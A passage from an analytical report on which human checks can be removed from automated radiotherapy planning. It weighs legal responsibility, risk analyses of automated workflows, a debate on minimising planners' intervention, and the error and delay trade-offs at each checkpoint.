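The Society of Radiographers' *Radiation regulations* stresses that the regulations are criminal law, and that the employer and everyone with a duty under them are responsible for complying. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* also provide a defence for anyone who took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. A signature alone would be weak support for that defence, and a physicist who had recorded the measured margin next to the one in the directive would be in a much better position.

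A hospital should bear much of the responsibility for a missed margin if it gives its reviewers no better way to check margins than the physicists had in the margin study. The Glasgow overdose also had causes beyond one person's wrong entry.

Employers must investigate and notify the authorities when they have reason to believe a patient may have received far too much radiation or, in radiotherapy, far too little. A target drawn too small can therefore be a reportable incident, but only if someone discovers the error.

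A manufacturer's responsibility depends on whether its software was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Patients have to show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to prove negligence. If a contouring program dropped ten slices and two reviewers missed the gap, their mistake wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed the patient, though the manufacturer might recover part of the money from the hospital. A mistyped margin would make a weaker case because the software used the value the user entered, so the patient would have to argue that a safe product would have flagged it.

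### When a signature becomes a formality

Critics of mandatory sign-off can cite the hazard test of the Radiation Planning Assistant, in which physicists treated contour approval largely as a formality. The requirement can also be unfair, because reviewers can take the blame for errors they had no realistic way to find.

Defenders of the signature can reply that it gives a named person the authority to refuse a plan and a reason to use that authority, and that it was never meant to find errors by itself. If something goes wrong, investigators also know whom to ask. Without a signature, the hospital could blame the manufacturer, which could in turn blame the hospital's settings, and the patient might struggle to get an explanation from either.

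The defenders are right that someone should remain accountable, but accountability protects patients only if it makes reviewers more careful, and there is little evidence that it does in radiotherapy. The closest evidence comes from Talcott and colleagues' test of chart rounds, in which doctors caught more planted errors as word of the test spread, perhaps because they expected someone to check their work. They had been professionally responsible for their reviews all along, so responsibility alone evidently wasn't enough. Hospitals could audit a sample of approved plans so that reviewers expect to be checked, and could require reviewers to record what they compared as well as their approval.

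## Which human checks can be removed, and which cannot yet?

For standard cases, hospitals can probably drop most manual tuning of plans and much of the editing of organ contours. They still need a doctor to review the target contour and a person to decide whether a patient suits the automated protocol. Physicists check margins by hand so unreliably that a hospital would lose little by giving that task to a program, although nobody has tested the replacement.

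### What eight hospitals feared most

In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (2025), De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues asked eight European centres to score the risks of a hypothetical workflow. An oncologist would select an automated protocol and staff would perform the CT. Software would then do everything else until an oncologist and a physicist reviewed the finished plan. The workflow was not specific to one type of cancer, used only the CT images and included no automated checks.

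At each centre, a team of at least one oncologist, one radiation therapist and two physicists scored a shared list of failures for occurrence, severity and detectability. All eight centres already used software to outline organs, and seven had experience with auto-planning. Only five had experience with automatic targets, so some teams scored a technology they hadn't used.

Teams also use scoring scales differently. One may never go above 7 for severity, while another gives 10s freely. De Kerf and colleagues therefore divided each score by the highest score the same centre had given on that scale, and multiplied the results:

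R* = (O / Oₘₐₓ) × (S / Sₘₐₓ) × (D / Dₘₐₓ)

R* reaches 1 only if a failure has the centre's top score on all three scales. A failure at 77% of the top score on each scale has an R* of about 0.46. For each step, the researchers averaged the R* values of every centre's riskiest failure.

| Step | Average R* of the riskiest failure | Standard deviation across centres |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review at the end | 0.46 | 0.17 |
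| Auto-contouring | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Auto-planning | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CT simulation | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Assigning the patient to a protocol | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Software that controls the sequence | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The centres disagreed too much for the 0.02 difference between manual review and auto-contouring to be meaningful. The difference between auto-planning and the other two is more likely to be real.

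De Kerf and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the centres were more wary of how people deal with automation than of the automation itself. The software that scored 0.07 just starts each program and passes files along. Auto-contouring scored almost as high as the human review, and the teams' riskiest cause of failure was poor generalisation, meaning that a model does badly on patients unlike its training cases. The high score for manual review also partly reflects the design of the exercise, because the workflow had one manual check and no automated ones to catch errors that the reviewers missed.

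De Kerf and colleagues worry most about "mid-level" errors. They argue that large deviations are easy to see and tiny ones hardly affect the patient, so the final review mainly has to catch those in between. A target that ends 4 mm too high might be an example. Reviewers who no longer draw contours may gradually lose the ability to notice such errors.

The concern about mid-sized errors is sound, but reviewers can miss large ones too. In the hazard test of the Radiation Planning Assistant, three physicists approved a target with ten slices missing.

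### What risk scores cannot prove

Dividing by each centre's maximum makes the centres easier to compare, but it removes any absolute measure of risk, as De Kerf and colleagues acknowledge. An R* of 0.46 is therefore not a 46% probability. The teams didn't score their conventional workflows in the same exercise, so the results can't show whether full automation would be safer or less safe than their current practice. Because the method scores each step by its riskiest failure, steps with more listed failures are more likely to score high.

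A similar analysis covered a real system, so its scores can be compared with what people did, which is rarely possible. *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021) lists 290 ways in which treatment planning with the Assistant could fail. A team of physicists, therapists, dosimetrists, a physician and developers needed twenty 90-minute meetings to score them all. Manual planning shares 164 of these failures, and the other 126 are specific to the automated tool. The ten with the highest scores came from automation bias, operator mistakes and software errors.

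According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of the 290 failures involved editing, reviewing and uploading contours. A workflow that runs without stopping would avoid many of these failures, but staff could no longer correct the contours before planning.

Twenty-one failures scored above 125, the team's threshold for action. After the developers removed unnecessary entry fields and improved the training, the average risk number fell from 56.3 to 33.7 and the highest from 486 to 288. Nealon and colleagues take this as evidence that the method reduces risk. But the lower scores reflect how much the experts expected the changes to help, rather than a count of actual errors.

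*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* lists the scores for the errors that the developers later planted:

- The experts gave a wrong choice of lymph node regions 2 out of 10 for detectability, near the easy end of the scale. Two of the first four residents missed it.
- They gave missing target slices a 5. None of the three physicists in the final round noticed them.

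The comparison isn't exact, because the experts may have been thinking of later checks too, whereas each test covered a single step. It is still a good reason not to drop a check just because experts consider the error easy to spot. Kisling and colleagues similarly warn that their own analysis may not represent the system's true risk.

### One person at the end, or a planner throughout

Some specialists would keep only the final check. ESTRO (2024) describes a workshop in Turin in October 2023, where 31 people from 12 countries discussed whether the human "pilot" of an automated workflow should come after contouring, at the very end, or nowhere. At first the participants hesitated to rely on a person only at the end. By the end of the second day opinion was moving that way, and some had concluded that "human intervention only makes things worse". ESTRO suggests that a risk exercise may have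 changed participants' minds, because the most severe mistake identified was a person starting the wrong automation protocol.

This is a weak reason for removing the check on contours. The wrong protocol is chosen before the run starts, so removing the contour check doesn't prevent that mistake. It also removes a chance to catch it, since a doctor who sees outlined lymph nodes in a man who needs only his prostate treated will notice the error. The exercise is a better argument for checking the protocol choice. The workshop and De Kerf's study are also not independent sources of opinion, because the study's eight centres joined through an open call at the same workshop.

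In *Parallel/Opposed*, Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026) present a debate on whether developers should design automated planning to minimise human intervention. Cardenas argues for this and Harms against it, but both reject unsupervised operation. They disagree mainly on whether planners should routinely work on a plan before clinicians approve it.

Cardenas would put the clinical goals into templates and scorecards, so that most cases run from start to finish and people deal with the exceptions. The studies he cites make a strong case:

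- Seven planners each planned 15 prostate cases with and without a knowledge-based model. With the model, the interquartile range of their quality scores was about half as wide.
- Clinicians who didn't know which plan was which chose the automated one for 29 of 30 head and neck patients. Active working time fell from 64 minutes to about half that.
- In a lung study of 56 patients, more than 75% of automated plans were acceptable without further tuning.

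He also points out that human review is inconsistent. When three physicians looked for possible improvements to head and neck plans, 83% of the flagged organs were flagged by only one physician.

Experience from routine use supports him. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* covers 1,000 consecutive head and neck patients at one institution. The automated plans gave several organs less dose than manual plans without sacrificing target coverage. But all these studies are about designing the dose, so they don't test whether a final reviewer would find a bad contour or a wrong prescription.

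Harms replies that planners learn how a system fails by working with it. If the software bypasses them, the people who must judge its output never gain that experience. He cites a survey, *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation*, in which 62% of dosimetrists said automated plans were less useful because they were hard to modify. He also cites several prospective studies in which physicians liked automated plans a few percentage points less in clinical use than in earlier testing.

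Harms and Cardenas both say the survey supports their position. Harms thinks it shows that planners need to be able to intervene, while Cardenas thinks a system that needs frequent intervention is badly designed.

Harms and Cardenas also disagree about a study of 50 automated breast plans. Without any changes, 37 plans (74%) met every dose goal, and after small manual changes, 43 (86%) did. Planners also adjusted about 13 of the 37 that already met the goals. Harms thinks the planners saw qualities that the goals don't capture, whereas Cardenas regards such adjustments as a source of unnecessary variation. The pass rates can't show whether these adjustments helped, because the plans already met every goal.

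*Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* reports that, judged by the usual dose goals, 43% of patients needed no manual changes to contours or plan, while 32% needed manual work on the dose. When the researchers then judged the plans by the estimated probability of controlling the tumour and of causing side effects, the manual work on the dose had little clinical advantage. This supports Cardenas for one common treatment, though the probabilities come from models rather than patient follow-up.

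The concern about lost skill is plausible. *Global spotlight editorial* generally favours automation but raises the same concern about passive use of the systems. However, Harms cites no study that measured whether planners who adjust automated plans catch more errors. Editing the software's output also doesn't guarantee that people examine it critically. In the Essen experiment, physicians who corrected automatic outlines left about 70% of the error in place. A hospital could protect skills more cheaply by having planners make some plans by hand and review test cases with planted errors.

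### Different levels for different steps

Callens, Malone and colleagues (2024), in *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?*, propose a scale of automation levels for radiotherapy, based on aviation, and describe the human role at each level. Such a scale is most useful if a hospital applies it to each step separately. Dose calculation and auto-contouring, two steps that Callens and colleagues discuss, show why.

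A second program can recalculate the dose and a physicist can measure the beam, so people can trust the calculation without redoing it. A target contour has no comparable reference to check it against. So it makes sense to automate the calculation almost completely and still have a doctor approve the target.

Callens and colleagues also list ways automation can make people worse at supervising. Operators may become complacent, have too much data to take in, or concentrate so hard on one item that they miss others. One proposed remedy is to give people and software complementary roles. In plan review, a program could compare the numbers while the doctor concentrates on the anatomy.

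The comparison with aviation is limited. A pilot can often see within seconds that the autopilot has done something odd, but if a contour leaves out part of a tumour, the cancer may not return for years, and the reviewer may never learn of the mistake.

### Four ways to arrange the review

The main alternatives are a check after every step, one final review, a review of flagged cases only, and no review. They can be roughly compared using the earlier invented example, in which 300 of 10,000 patients have a serious contouring error. The comparison assumes that, in the flagged-only design, a program flags 90% of bad contours and 15% of sound ones, and that the two final reviewers see only the flagged plans but are as good at finding errors as before.

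| Design | Plans that people review | Errors that reach patients | What it saves | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check after every step | 10,000, several times | 18 | Little, because the file waits at each stop | Those with no visible trace, such as a wrong margin |
| One final review | 10,000, once | 60 | Waiting between steps | Plausible contours with a good dose on them |
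| Flagged cases only | 1,725 | 84 | Most of the reviewing time as well | Anything the program fails to recognise |
| No review | 0 | 300 | All reviewing time | All of them, including faults repeated in every patient |

Of the 84 errors that get through in the flagged-only design, the program passes 30 and the reviewers miss 54. But a flag might make the oncologist look harder. If the oncologist caught 80% of the errors in flagged plans instead of 50%, 52 would get through, fewer than when people review every plan.

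The result depends heavily on how many bad contours the program flags. If it flags only 60%, at least 120 errors reach patients, however careful the reviewers are. The best programs described earlier caught 96–97%, but only in tests with artificial errors.

*A semi‐automated workflow for cohort‐wise preparation of radiotherapy data for dose‐response modeling* uses flagged-only review for research data. In a test with 50 patients, an oncologist reviewed only the automatic organ contours that the program had flagged. The team checked all 50 cases for problems in extracting and cleaning the data, but nobody reviewed the contours that the program had passed, so the test can't show how many of those were bad. In research, a few bad contours may not change the result much because they are averaged with many others, but that averaging doesn't help a patient treated on a bad contour.

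If all review were removed, the software would have to make serious contouring errors in no more than 0.18% of patients, compared with 3% in the example, to match the 18 errors in the first row. By the rule of three, a hospital would need to check about 1,700 patients carefully and find no such errors to support a claim that the rate is that low.

Hospitals could also have doctors check contours early without pausing the automation. The software could start on a first plan while the doctor was still reviewing the target, as in online adaptive sessions with Ethos, so the check would add little time to most cases. Nobody seems to have measured whether doctors catch more errors in automated plans this way.

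### Checkpoint by checkpoint

The last column of the next table gives a judgement for standard cases, such as a man with localised prostate cancer and ordinary anatomy.

| Checkpoint | What it catches | What could replace it | Strength of the evidence | Standard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol choice | Wrong patient or template, or a patient outside the intended use | Software that compares the choice with the diagnosis and history | Weak, mostly expert scores | Keep |
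| Prescription and margins | Entries that differ from the directive | Hospital defaults, alerts, a program that measures margins | One small planted-error study; replacements untested | Keep the doctor's approval, automate the measuring |
| Target contours | Missed tumour, unneeded tissue, wrong region | Nothing reliable yet | Moderate that unedited targets can do harm; none on how many bad ones an oncologist's final review catches | Keep |
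| Organ contours | Outlines that distort the dose near a limit | A second network that flags doubtful outlines | Fair for prostate and breast, thinner elsewhere | Review flagged organs and those close to the target |
| Plan quality | Poor compromises between target and organs | Auto-planning with a dose scorecard | The strongest of the seven, provided the contours are right | Drop routine tuning, keep approval |
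| Physics plan review | Mismatched records, wrong isocentre or CT | Chart-checking software, second dose calculation | Good for exact comparisons, weak for wrong intentions | Automate the comparisons, keep a shorter review |
| Imaging at treatment | Wrong position, organs that have moved | Nothing in the planning software | Moderate, from incident reports and repeated scans | Keep |

*Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* directly supports handling targets and organs differently. Manual edits to the organ contours made no clinically relevant difference to estimated tumour control or side effects in any case. Edits to the target mattered in 23% of cases, because without them the estimated chance of controlling the tumour would have been too low. The software could make a satisfactory new plan once somebody had corrected the target, so these patients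 needed a doctor to check the contour but no manual planning.

Results for other organ contours are similar, though researchers are cautious. Wyatt, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *A combined automatic organ at risk contouring and synthetic Computed Tomography solution*, tested automatic contours for pelvic treatments planned from MRI. For every organ except the bowel, the average dose difference from the manual workflow was at most 1 Gy or 1 percentage point, but they still want careful review and editing for each patient. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* cites a product whose organ contours needed major correction only 2% of the time, but says somebody must always review them.

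Their caution is reasonable because the average difference can be small even when one outline is badly wrong. But a doctor could still spend less time checking organs far from the beams and more time checking the target.

The developers of the Assistant stopped counting the physicists' contour approval as quality assurance after the physicists missed the gap in the target, according to *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*. Instead, the oncologist has to review the contours before approving the final plan. This change is sensible, but the developers had not tested how many contour errors the oncologist would catch at that point.

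For margins, Court and colleagues expect changes to the software to work better than training or warnings in a manual. Training reaches only those who attend, and people forget the details. Users also learn to ignore alerts that appear too often. Even with hospital defaults, somebody has to decide when a patient needs a different margin.

A hospital should also test auto-planning on its own patients before it stops tuning plans. In *A multi-centre evaluation of deep learning based radiotherapy planning*, a breast planning model with its original settings met the clinical goals less often than the hospitals' own plans. After the researchers adjusted the settings with patient data from four hospitals, the results were comparable.

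### Patients who don't fit the protocol

These judgements don't apply to patients who have had radiotherapy before, have an implant in the treated area or have unusual anatomy. The planning CT doesn't show how much dose an organ has already received, so a plan can meet every standard limit and still be dangerous. Metal implants spoil part of the image and can have the wrong density in the dose calculation. Earlier surgery may have removed or moved the landmarks a contouring network depends on.

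Neugebauer and colleagues consider their workflow suitable only for well-defined targets that are clearly visible on the planning CT. A patient's general health can also require an exception. Harms gives the example of someone with interstitial lung disease, for whom sparing healthy lung may matter more than the usual priorities. A planner can adjust for this in a few minutes, but a fixed protocol applies the same priorities it would for normal lungs.

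The centres in the study by De Kerf and colleagues said that departures from the standard, such as repeat radiotherapy, were common. Yet they gave patient assignment a fairly low score of 0.18. Part of the danger is probably counted under auto-contouring instead, because accepting an unsuitable patient into the workflow may lead to a bad contour.

Software can screen out the most obvious mismatches between a scan and a model's training data. In a debate covered by Physics World's *Will future radiotherapy be delivered entirely by AI bots*, one speaker, Dekker, complained that AI given a scan of the head "will draw you a liver". The early Assistant checked that the scan showed a pelvis, which would prevent that mistake, but a pelvis with a much fuller bladder than any in the training data would still pass.

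The person who assigns patients to the protocol becomes more important as other checks are removed. If 100 of every 1,000 patients are unsuitable and staff recognise 90 of them, the other 10 still go through a workflow that nobody has tested on patients like them. Until there is better evidence, hospitals should send doubtful cases through the conventional process, including contour approval before planning.

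### Delay, staff shortages and missed errors

Keeping a check can also harm patients if it delays their treatment. Cardenas cites a review in which every four weeks of delay before radiotherapy for head and neck cancer was associated with a 9% higher risk of death (a hazard ratio of 1.09). Suppose 40% of these patients would otherwise die during follow-up. If delay causes the extra deaths and the risk rises steadily with time, starting two weeks earlier would prevent about 13 deaths per 1,000 patients. That would be a large benefit, but the link may not be causal, because patients who wait longer may differ in other ways that affect survival.

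But most of a two-week wait has causes other than the contour check. If the check adds a full day, the same calculation gives about one extra death per 1,000 patients. In the 10,000-patient example, dropping the check lets through 42 additional serious contouring errors, or about four per 1,000. The check would then prevent more deaths than it causes if more than about a fifth of those errors were fatal. Nobody knows that share, and it surely varies between cancers. A hospital can largely avoid this trade-off by having the doctor review the target on the same day.

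Staff shortages are a stronger reason to automate planning than to drop the target review. Cardenas cites a 2022 American survey with vacancy rates of 10.7% for radiation therapists and 11.4% for dosimetrists. Auto-planning directly reduces dosimetrists' work, whereas the target review usually takes little of an oncologist's time. In Shanghai, oncologists spent three to eight minutes correcting each rectal target. Even if a Heidelberg doctor spent ten minutes on the target after the nine-minute run, preparation would take about 19 minutes instead of 87.

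Where oncologists are so scarce that patients wait months or go untreated, an imperfect organ contour is clearly acceptable if the alternative is no treatment. Dekker argued in the debate that AI is particularly unsuitable for low- and middle-income countries because it won't give everyone equally good care. ARCHERY's cervical results are evidence against such a broad claim. But 85% of its prostate plans passed, so a clinic that used them without review would treat about one man in seven with a plan that failed the study's standard.
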